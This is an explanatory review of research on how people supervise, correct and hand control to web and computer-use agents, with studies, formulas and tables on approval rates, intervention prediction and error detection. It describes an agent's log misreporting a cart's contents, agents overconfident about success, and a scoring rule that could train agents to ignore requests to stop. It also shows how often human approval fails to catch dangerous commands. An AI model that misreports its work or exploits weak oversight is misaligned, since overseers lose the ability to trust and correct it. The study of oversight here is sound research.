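- **Planning together.** If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then shows a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins. Suppose a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official charger can correct the plan before the agent wastes any time.
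- **Working together.** The user can take over the browser at any moment. The agent can also ask for help, but its instructions tell it to try other ways of completing the task first.
- **Approving actions.** The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. A click could do anything from opening a menu to placing an order, so a model judges whether that particular click needs approval.

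The researchers first tested the system with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that may require browsing, reading files and writing code. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user was a language model given extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. The other was a stronger model, o4-mini, without that information.

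| Set-up | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | None |
| With a user who had extra information | 51.9% | 10% |
| With a user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |

Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that even light human feedback could help a lot. But the users also commented on the agents' plans, and they supplied the answer themselves whenever the agents failed to give one. The informed user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 questions. The total improvement was about 35 questions, so much of it may have come from the user answering instead of guiding the agents. The researchers also found that this user gave away the answer in 6% of the tasks where the agents gave a final answer.

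The other simulated user may have helped no more than a better model could have. Running on o4-mini with no user, Magentic-UI scored 42.5% on a separate set of GAIA questions, almost exactly what the GPT-4o agents scored with o4-mini as their helper. The match could be partly a coincidence because the question sets differ, but upgrading the model is usually cheaper than employing a person to help it. People working alone score 92% on GAIA, far above either pair.

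### What happened with real users

Mozannar's team also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. All had some experience with AI agents, but none had used this one. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The participants gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five of the 12 said they would like to use it often. They liked editing the plan, usually to add a preference of their own. Half thought it unnecessary to approve an item before it went into the cart, while several wanted to approve payments. CAPTCHAs rejected two participants even after they had taken over the browser. Many wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one said watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

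*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports results from what appear to be the same sessions. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes wrong in five of ten and the aquarium savings wrong in ten of twelve. In total, 16 of the 31 results were wrong, even though the person could edit the plan, take over the browser and inspect every step.

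In the failed pizza order, the participant added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section. The study shows that being able to correct an agent is of little use to someone who doesn't notice the mistake. Nobody tried the same tasks without an agent, so it's unclear whether participants would have done better alone.

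The researchers then tried to make mistakes easier to find. They showed 12 people three kinds of summary of a finished task. A list of the task's requirements helped most, and a flowchart of the agent's process helped least. The researchers built a new display around the list and added the agent's assumptions. In the coffee order, such a display might show that the agent had assumed the price limit excluded delivery.

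Another 12 people tested the new display. They found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are imprecise with so few people, but faster checking could do harm if it makes people surer of wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

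### Working at the same time

In CowPilot and Magentic-UI, only one party controls the browser at a time. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and agent work in a shared workspace without taking turns. Either can edit the work or send several messages in a row. The software notifies the agent when the shared work changes, a message arrives or nothing has happened for a while. The agent can then act, write to the person or wait.

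The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. They involved searching and editing but not clicking through ordinary websites, so the results apply only indirectly to web agents.

In the first test, GPT-4o played the user and had preferences or knowledge that the agent lacked. The researchers compared agents that worked alone with agents that could collaborate and had an extra step for deciding whether to act, send a message or wait. Counting only delivered work, the collaborative agents did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered four models on three tasks. But in nine of the 12, they were less likely to deliver a result within the 30-step limit, often because they ignored messages or repeated themselves.

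Counting a missing result as zero changes the picture. On travel planning, GPT-4o alone delivered 87.3% of plans with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. With the simulated user, it delivered 73.5% with an average quality of 0.667. Its overall scores were therefore

$0.873 \times 0.591 \approx 0.516 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.735 \times 0.667 \approx 0.490$

so collaboration made it slightly worse. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 0.571 alone and 0.642 with the user, a clear gain.

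In the second test, 99 real people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. Every session produced a result, because people made sure that the work got done. The users then preferred the joint result to the work of an agent alone in most cases:

| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with working together (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 76% to 96% | 3.78 |
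| Analysing data | 74% | 62% to 86% | 4.06 |
| Writing about related work | 66% | 53% to 79% | 3.06 |

This is better evidence than CowPilot's that outside users can improve on what an agent produces alone. The agent working alone had only the original request, while the pair could also use what the person said along the way, so some of the gain probably came from learning the person's preferences. People may also favour a result they helped to make. Shao and colleagues did not test people working without an agent, so the pair might have done worse, or taken longer, than the person alone.

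The researchers found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions, such as an agent working without telling the user what it was doing. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by asking a question the person had already answered.

For each of two tasks, 20 professionals compared working without turns with a version that made person and agent alternate. On both tasks, 70% preferred working without turns. The quality of the work hardly changed, at 0.84 against 0.81 for travel plans. Being free to step in at any time seems to have improved the experience more than the result.

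### Dividing up a shared plan

Cocoa, a tool for academic research (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), avoids some of the confusion over who is doing what by assigning each step of a plan to either the person or the agent. The plan sits inside the document where the researcher already keeps notes. The agent works through its steps and pauses when it reaches one that belongs to the researcher. The researcher can correct the result of a step, change the plan and run the later steps again. A similar plan for the coffee order might have the agent find bags at three shops, the buyer choose one, and the agent fill in the address.

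Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chatbot, both running on the same GPT-4o agent, for questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chatbot. The two tools did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful their results were. With Cocoa, the researchers spent less of the session just reading the agent's output (33.6% compared with 54.1%) and more editing and directing the work.

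Although participants could decide how to divide the work, most gave nearly every step to the agent in these sessions, partly because they were curious and short of time. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and writing. Their choices also depended on the stage of the project, so a fixed division of labour would not have suited them.

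Letting the person help carry out the plan, as well as write it, may have its own benefits. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) used simulated tools to test a GPT-3.5 assistant whose users edited a plan and then took part in each step. Feng and colleagues summarise its finding as better performance but a heavy mental load.

The table compares the main studies. Only the CowPilot study included people working without an agent, and its participants were the tool's own developers.

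| Tool | Users | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot | Three of the authors | Agent alone and person alone | 95% of tasks completed, against 48% and 89% |
| Magentic-UI | Simulated | Agents alone | 42.6% or 51.9% correct, against 30.3% |
| Magentic-UI | 12 real people | No other set-up | 16 of 31 finished attempts wrong |
| Collaborative Gym | Simulated | Agent alone | Usually better work, but less often delivered |
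| Collaborative Gym | 99 real people | Agent alone | Joint result preferred in 66% to 86% of cases |
| Cocoa | 16 real researchers | Chatbot with the same agent | Easier to steer, but no more useful |

### What commercial agents hand back

Commercial browser agents share control less evenly than these prototypes, since they work alone by default. The companies' help pages from the second half of 2026 reserve different steps for the user:

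| Step | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Google's auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | The user fills in a secure form | Google's password manager can do it with permission | Needs permission to enter sensitive information |
| Paying | The user confirms, or sometimes completes the step | The user may have to take over | Not allowed, so the user pays |
| Creating an account | The user confirms account commitments | The user may have to take over | Not allowed |

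OpenAI's sign-in form sends the password straight to the remote browser, and the model never receives it. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then stays logged in until the session expires, so later tasks may not require another login. ChatGPT asks for approval in the chat before confirming a booking or making a payment. If it gets stuck, it asks the user to take over from a phone or computer. The older ChatGPT agent had users log in by taking over the whole browser, and it took no screenshots during the takeover. It then tried to continue from the same point, but OpenAI warned that it sometimes had to re-establish the run or ask the user to take over again.

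Google asks users to review a plan before auto browse starts, much as Magentic-UI does. The agent may then hand the browser to the user to make a payment, accept a site's terms or create an account. It is also meant to ask for confirmation before sending messages, submitting forms or scheduling events. Google warns that the agent may ask the user to take over a step it could normally do itself, which wastes the user's time just as a needless question does.

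Claude in Chrome can ask the user before each action, have an automatic safety check review each action, or skip approvals altogether. The automatic check is the default in the newer side panel. If the check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking the user about each step. Even with approvals skipped, the agent needs explicit permission to delete something permanently or enter sensitive information. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, it may not make purchases in any of the three modes. Anthropic has become stricter about purchases since the 2025 pilot, which only asked the user before making one. OpenAI's cloud browser stopped at every payment in July, but OpenAI has since let it do more.

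Unlike all these confirmations, CowPilot's five-second window treats silence as consent, so the agent may order the wrong coffee if the buyer looks away. ChatGPT waits for the buyer to answer before it places the order. Waiting is safer for a payment, but few people would want to approve every action in a task. On ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 61 tool calls per task.

An agent that works in the background until it needs help also hands the buyer a task they haven't been following. Before correcting the address form, the buyer may have to work out what is in the cart, which shop the agent chose and what it has already tried. Some Magentic-UI users found its summaries enough to catch up, but another said that after missing a point in the run, "it's hard for me to go back".

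## Predicting when the person needs to step in

An agent that works in the background saves the buyer effort only if it asks for help at the right moments. If it never asks, it may send the coffee to the wrong address, and if it asks before every click, the buyer might as well place the order by hand. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, published in February 2026 by several of CowPilot's developers, approaches this by predicting how likely a particular user is to take over at each step.

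Let $y_t$ be 1 if the user intervenes at step $t$ and 0 if not. The model estimates

$p(y_t = 1 \mid o_t, \hat{a}_t, \tau_{t-1})$

where $o_t$ is the current page, $\hat{a}_t$ is the action the agent is about to take, and $\tau_{t-1}$ is the record of everything the person and agent have done so far. If the model expects an intervention, the agent stops and asks. Otherwise it carries on.

This approach predicts when users would step in, which is not always when they should. People using Magentic-UI accepted many wrong results, and a model that imitated them perfectly would not have flagged those mistakes either.

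### Four hundred shared tasks

To train such a model, the researchers collected CowCorpus, a set of 400 task records. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each did 20 tasks with CowPilot, which ran on GPT-4o. Ten of the tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, were the same for everyone. Each participant chose the other ten, and about 58% of these involved looking something up. Participants could try a task up to three times and pick which attempt to submit, so the corpus may leave out some of the worst runs.

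On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the participants' own tasks, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. The paper gives a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages imply only about 500.

People stepped in for three main reasons:

- **Errors.** The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or kept repeating an invalid action. In one case, it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
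- **Preferences.** The agent ignored a stated condition, such as shoes under $100, or the user had left something out. Some people realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.
- **Difficult pages.** The agent couldn't handle a dropdown menu or CAPTCHA, or part of a page failed to load. Some users also took over in advance to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo.

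A newer agent would make fewer errors and handle dropdown menus better, so users' preferences would probably cause a larger share of the interventions.

### Four styles of user

The researchers described each user with four measures. Suppose a coffee order takes ten steps, and the buyer performs steps 4, 5 and 9 while the agent performs the other seven:

- Intervention frequency is the number of interventions divided by all steps. Steps 4 and 5 form one intervention and step 9 another, so it is 2/10, or 20%.
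- Intervention intensity is the person's steps divided by the agent's steps: 3/7, or 43%.
- Position is how far through the task the person's steps come, on average: $(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6$.
- Handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again. Here it is 100%.

A clustering program then sorted the 20 users into four groups with similar measures.

| Style | How the user steps in | What happens afterwards |
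|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent finishes most tasks |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | The user tends to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, for many steps, and fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, briefly and earlier | The user consistently hands control back |

An agent could use these differences. A takeover user needs a page that is ready to finish by hand, while a collaborative user needs an agent that can pick up where they stop. But the researchers told the program to make four groups, and it would have done so even if the users differed only by degree. The groups averaged five people each, so another 20 users might divide differently.

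### How well models predicted interventions

The researchers left out the hands-off users and trained two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on part of the remaining data. The counts in the table come from the published rates, which imply that the test had 251 steps, of which 37 were interventions.

| Model | Interventions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
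| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 34 | About 188 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.243 |

The paper's main claim is that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, from very low starting points. Untrained Gemma asked at almost nine steps in ten. Untrained LLaVA caught none of the 37 interventions, and at 29 of them its reply apparently counted as neither "ask" nor "continue". Some of LLaVA's gain may therefore have come from learning to answer in the right format.

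The trained Gemma was 85.3% accurate, the same as a program that never asks the person to step in. It correctly predicted eight interventions but also raised eight false alarms, so the total number of errors was the same. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy is a poor measure here because interventions are rare.

Training made the requests more precise. Half of the trained Gemma's requests came at steps where the user had intervened, compared with 18% of GPT-4o's. But the trained Gemma still missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

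Which model is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let $m$ be the cost of missing an intervention and $c$ the cost of a false alarm. The trained Gemma costs $29m + 8c$ and Gemini costs $16m + 74c$, so Gemini is better if

$13m > 66c, \quad \text{or} \quad m > 5.1c$

Avoiding one missed correction would easily be worth five needless questions when the agent is booking a non-refundable flight, so the untrained Gemini would be the better choice there. It might not be worth that many when the agent is buying a cheap bag of coffee.

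The researchers also trained LLaVA further for each style of user except hands-off. The specialised models generally did best on their own group, but on the takeover group, the hands-on model did better than the takeover model, which had only 11 intervention steps as training examples.

In another test, Claude's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.4% when it could see the person's earlier actions. Those rates match 45 and 48 correct steps out of 59, so the gain may be only three steps.

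### The timing score

Accuracy treats a request one step too early like one ten steps too early. The researchers therefore created the Perfect Timing Score, which penalises early false alarms more the further they are from the real intervention. For each intervention, the printed formula is

$\text{PTS} = \frac{1}{\sigma(1)} \, \sigma\!\left(I - 0.2 \sum_i d_i^2\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$

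Here $I$ is 1 if the model flags exactly the right step and 0 if not, and $d_i$ is how many steps too early each false alarm came. Dividing by $\sigma(1)$ makes the highest possible score 1.

Suppose the buyer takes over at step 6 to correct the address:

| When the agent asks | Score from the printed formula |
|---|---|
| Step 6 only | 1.00 |
| Steps 5 and 6 | 0.94 |
| Steps 3 and 6 | 0.42 |
| Step 5 only | 0.62 |
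| Never | 0.68 |

The last row can't be right. An agent that never asks has $I = 0$ and no false alarms, which gives $\sigma(0)/\sigma(1) \approx 0.68$, but the paper's results list 0 for that strategy. The formula also gives staying silent a higher score than asking one step early, although most buyers would prefer the agent to ask early. The researchers must have calculated their results differently, perhaps by scoring a missed intervention as zero.

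The trained Gemma's score of 0.303 is barely above Claude Sonnet 4's 0.293, whatever rule they used. With only 37 interventions in the test, one better-timed request could reverse the order. The trained model is much smaller and probably cheaper to run at every step, which may be a better reason to use it than its score.

### What users thought of it

The researchers added their predictor to CowPilot to make PlowPilot, which asks users to step in only when it predicts they will want to, instead of letting them check every step. They invited the original 20 participants to try it, and four came back. Ratings averaged 26.5% higher across six questions answered on a seven-point scale. The paper's abstract reports a 36.8% rise in how useful users found the agent, but the paper's description of the study supports only the 26.5% figure.

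People probably liked PlowPilot better than the earlier version, CowPilot. The four returning users rated it 5.75 out of 7 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. But the study can't show that predicting interventions caused the improvement, because the researchers compared the new ratings with earlier ratings of CowPilot and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. Returning users had practice, and those who disliked CowPilot may not have come back.

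When asked whether they finished faster than they would have alone, users gave CowPilot an average rating of 4.05 and PlowPilot 5.25. These averages seem to come from different groups, CowPilot's from all 20 users and PlowPilot's from the four who returned, because four whole-number ratings can't average 4.05 but 20 can.

Users might also have been pleased just to be interrupted less often, regardless of the timing. A fairer test would give some people the same number of requests at random moments. It would also measure how many tasks were completed correctly, since users may like an agent that rarely interrupts them but makes mistakes they don't notice.

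### Handing over when failure looks likely

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, included a random comparison of this kind, although their agent handed over to a stronger model instead of a person. They used OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop computer work, and the method works like this:

1. A small open model attempts some practice tasks. The software saves the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the start and after each action, and labels it according to whether that part of the task went well.
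2. On a new task, the software measures how far the current state lies from the past successes and the past failures. The risk score is $u = d_{\text{pass}}^2 - d_{\text{fail}}^2$, which is high when the state looks more like a failure.
3. If the score passes a threshold, Claude Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task. The threshold depends on what share of tasks the owner is willing to hand over.

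With each of four small models, this method completed 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points more tasks than handing over the same share at random. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Opus together completed 73.7% of tasks, about the same as Opus alone (72.9%), and cost 19% less.

This is much better evidence than the PlowPilot study that an agent's risk of failure can guide a handover. But a person may be a less convenient helper than Opus, which can start at once from the latest screenshot and recent steps. A buyer who gets a message at work may take an hour to reply.

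The most uncertain moment is not always the best one to hand over, either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews a rule that also considers how well the helper would do. The agent should hand over only if

$\ell_{\text{agent}} > \ell_{\text{person}} + c$

where $\ell$ is the expected loss if that party decides and $c$ is the cost of asking. Suppose a mistake wastes a $15 bag of coffee and asking costs 25 cents. If the agent has a 20% chance of getting the address wrong and the buyer a 1% chance, the expected losses are $3.00 and $0.15, so the buyer should take over. If the agent has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong grind but a novice buyer has a 45% chance, the agent should decide, even though it is less sure.

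The method in LEASH also needs access to a model's internal state, which companies do not offer for their best models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of predicting whether an agent's next click would miss. Only eight worked with the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The ranking of these eight on open models barely predicted their ranking on closed ones (average correlation 0.08). A developer therefore has to test a warning method on the model it will monitor.

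Asking a model how confident it is sometimes helps predict its mistakes. On one set of screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence separated good clicks from bad ones with a score of 0.966, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judging whether a whole task will succeed is harder. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. If such an agent asked for help only when it expected to fail, it would often carry on when it should stop. Telling the agents to look for bugs in the work made their estimates more realistic.

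An agent can also respond to its own uncertainty without asking a person for help. *WebUncertainty* (2026) describes an agent that changes how far ahead it plans and compares possible actions more carefully when it is unsure. Running on GPT-4-Turbo, it completed 46.9% of WebArena tasks, compared with 43.1% for a strong earlier agent.

### Training agents to ask for help

Some developers train the agent itself to decide when to ask. If a request is unclear, the phone agent described in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) asks one question and continues after the answer. If it reaches a payment or deletion, it stops on that screen and hands control to the user. The agent already had separate actions for asking and for handing over control, and a later stage of training taught it when to use them.

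Knowing when a person needs to step in is the hard part. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed three to five essential details from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them unclear. With all the details, four leading models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask a simulated person, they completed 4% to 24%. GPT-5.5, added later, reached 29%.

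The models couldn't have solved this by asking everything at the start. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the written request. A web agent has the same problem if a shop offers a choice of delivery dates only at checkout.

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward. It earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received the share of gaps it had found. If a task has four gaps and the model asks five questions, three of which each find a different gap, the total is

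$3 \times 0.3 - 2 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{3}{4} = 1.45$

After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database work also helped with programming, and vice versa, so the skill might carry over to browsing. But each test used only 30 tasks, and none involved websites.

The reward also tolerates a lot of wasted questions. With four gaps, finding another one earns $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$, so a question with probability $p$ of finding it is worth asking when

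$0.55p > 0.1(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.154$

The model therefore gains from asking even if five of every six such questions are useless. A shopper would probably want a larger penalty.

Current agents ask few useful questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 browser tasks. Simulated users rewrote each request in their own words and could answer up to five questions. The models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% were about something the user had left out. Average task completion, which gives partial credit on some tasks, fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the users' versions.

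Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the lost points. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on what the user wanted but did it wrongly. Another 11.2% lost points because the agent stopped where the user had asked it to, such as before sending an offer. The original checker counted these stops as failures, so training an agent only to maximise such scores could teach it to ignore requests to wait.

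Tests on phone apps show similar trade-offs. *AmbiBench* (2026) found that most agents could ask questions but seldom detected the need to. *iPrefBench* found that adding a stage for questions raised success but also led to more needless questions. Some answers are already in the user's records. In *MemU-Bench* (2026), asking questions raised one model's success rate from 13.6% to 39.0%, while a system that used stored history reached 52.5% with fewer extra steps. This comparison favours stored history because the simulated users could give only rough clues, as if they had forgotten the details.

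Timing becomes harder still when one person supervises several agents. If three agents ask for help at once, two have to wait, so a question worth asking when the person is free may not be worth asking when they are busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. An agent that needs a missing fact can search for it, ask the person, or ask and keep searching, then withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because the person can reply while it continues with that work. The coffee agent could ask about the grind at once and compare delivery charges while it waits.

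## When a person's involvement helps and when it does not

An agent loses little time if it compares delivery charges while it waits for the buyer to choose a coffee grind, but the buyer still has to read the question and answer it. A buyer who also watches the browser may correct a wrong address, miss it, or change an order that was already right. Whether the buyer's involvement helps depends on how often each of these happens and how long it takes.

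### A simple model

Let $p$ be the agent's success rate when it works alone, $c$ the share of its failures that the person catches and repairs, and $s$ the share of its good runs that the person spoils. (Earlier formulas used $c$ for the cost of a question.) The person and agent together then succeed at a rate of

$J = p + (1-p)c - ps$

CowPilot reports a success rate of 48% for the agent alone and 95% for the agent working with a user. If users spoiled none of the runs the agent would have completed alone, they rescued about 90% of the failing ones, so $c$ was about 0.90. But they may have spoiled some. If they rescued every failing run, they could have spoiled about 10% of the good ones and still reached 95%.

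With a weak agent, this uncertainty hardly matters. With a strong one, it decides whether the person should be there at all. The pair does better than the agent alone only if

$(1-p)c > ps, \quad \text{or} \quad s < \frac{(1-p)c}{p}$

If the agent succeeds 98% of the time, as the best agents did on the office test, and $c$ is still 0.90, the limit is $0.02 \times 0.90 / 0.98 \approx 0.018$. A person who spoils more than about 1.8% of good runs therefore makes the results worse. The buyer can easily spoil a run by mistyping a postcode, rejecting the right bag, or leaving a request for approval unanswered until the coffee sells out.

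The person's time is a separate cost. If a failed task loses $L$ and the person's time is worth $w$, taking part pays when

$L\,[(1-p)c - ps] > w$

A wrong bag might waste $15, and watching the order might take a minute, worth 50 cents. With $c$ at 0.90 and no spoiled runs, watching pays until the agent's success rate reaches about 96%. For a $600 flight that takes five minutes to supervise, it pays until the rate reaches about 99.5%.

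### Do pairs beat the better partner?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. The table gives the effects in Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the pair did worse.

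| Comparison | Effect ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
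| Against the better, on creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than by themselves. But when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they must have overruled at least 5.5% of its correct answers. When classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

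These results don't transfer directly to web agents. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, whereas a web agent acts unless somebody stops it. The experiments also predate the first commercial browser agents. And when someone buys coffee with an agent, each partner is better at a different part of the task. The buyer knows more about what they like to drink, and the agent can compare thirty bags, which a person would find tedious. Dividing the task this way might work better than having both partners judge everything, but only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone ($g$ = 0.22), a difference that chance could explain.

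The experiments may also have given people too little opportunity to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told whether their answers were right. A typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, pairs scored about +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. When the AI explained its advice, pairs scored +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

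None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the gap. But the idea is plausible, and it is relevant to shopping. A buyer who receives the wrong coffee learns of the agent's mistake days after ordering, but one whose agent missed a cheaper shop may never find out and so keep trusting it.

### Finding an agent's mistakes

To repair a failure, a person has to notice it and work out what went wrong. Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) tested only the second step in *ReUseIt*. They had six people each examine recordings of three web-agent runs, along with the agent's written plan, and told them that every run had failed.

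On average, participants spent about 15 minutes finding the faults and another 16 writing advice for the agent, or roughly ten minutes per task. The agent's runs on these tasks averaged about a minute and a half. Many of the faults were small, such as pressing the "+" beside "children" to add an adult to a hotel booking. Even after replaying the recordings, participants weren't sure what had caused some of the failures.

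The participants' advice helped a little. The agent's success rate rose by about 5.4 percentage points, from 68.1%, when it used plans that they had rewritten. One participant didn't want to spend so long on instructions for a task, saying "I would have already been able to do that myself".

Software improved the success rate more than people did. ReUseIt has the agent attempt a task and several variations of it, then turns the failures into checks and the successes into fallback actions. After setting the number of passengers, for example, the agent might check that the page shows the right number and try another button if it doesn't. On the same six tasks, this raised the success rate to 86.5%. When nine people later had the chance to improve the resulting plans, the rate rose only to 87.0%. The agent ran on GPT-4o, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

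Real users also have to notice that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that did not show. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), people missed the hidden defects but felt confident, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A buyer does the same by reading "Thank you for your order" and closing the tab instead of opening the order to look for the word "decaf".

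*Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 users and found that people could describe lapses in their checking afterwards but might not notice them as they happened. This fits the Magentic-UI sessions, in which people accepted many wrong results.

Agents with similar success rates can require different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose success rates without human review were 0.3 percentage points apart. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that the second system gave better signs of which results were doubtful.

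Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, studied use outside the laboratory by analysing 221 Reddit posts and interviewing 14 users of agents that operate screens. People complained of mistaken purchases and of too many requests for confirmation. To protect themselves, users watched the agent, narrowed its tasks or ran it on an isolated system, all of which took considerable effort. The posts show that some users resent both the errors and the work of preventing them, but not how common these problems are, because the researchers searched for words such as "mistake" and "fault".

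### Approving without checking

Asking for permission before each action may not ensure that a person considers it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming tool approve 97% of such requests.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

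The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was replacing these approvals with an automatic check by default. That check stopped 89% of the same commands. A full comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that human approval and the automatic check each block.

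The table shows how much a low catch rate matters in the model. It gives the share of good runs a person can spoil before the pair does worse than the agent alone.

| Agent's success rate alone | Person repairs 90% of failures | Person repairs 13.6% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 13.6% |
| 80% | 22.5% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 98% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

A shopper might catch wrong orders more or less often than a tester catches dangerous commands. But CowPilot's users raised GPT-4o's success rate from 48% to 95%, and if they had repaired only 13.6% of its failures, the rate would have risen to about 55%. Those users were CowPilot's own developers, whose situation was very different from that of someone approving their fiftieth request of the afternoon.

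People pay more attention to some requests for approval than others. Users of Anthropic's tool reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Plans may simply contain more to object to than single commands. They also come up less often and deal with choices the user cares about. For the coffee order, a single summary before payment would probably get a closer look than twenty requests for permission to click.

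### What delegation saves

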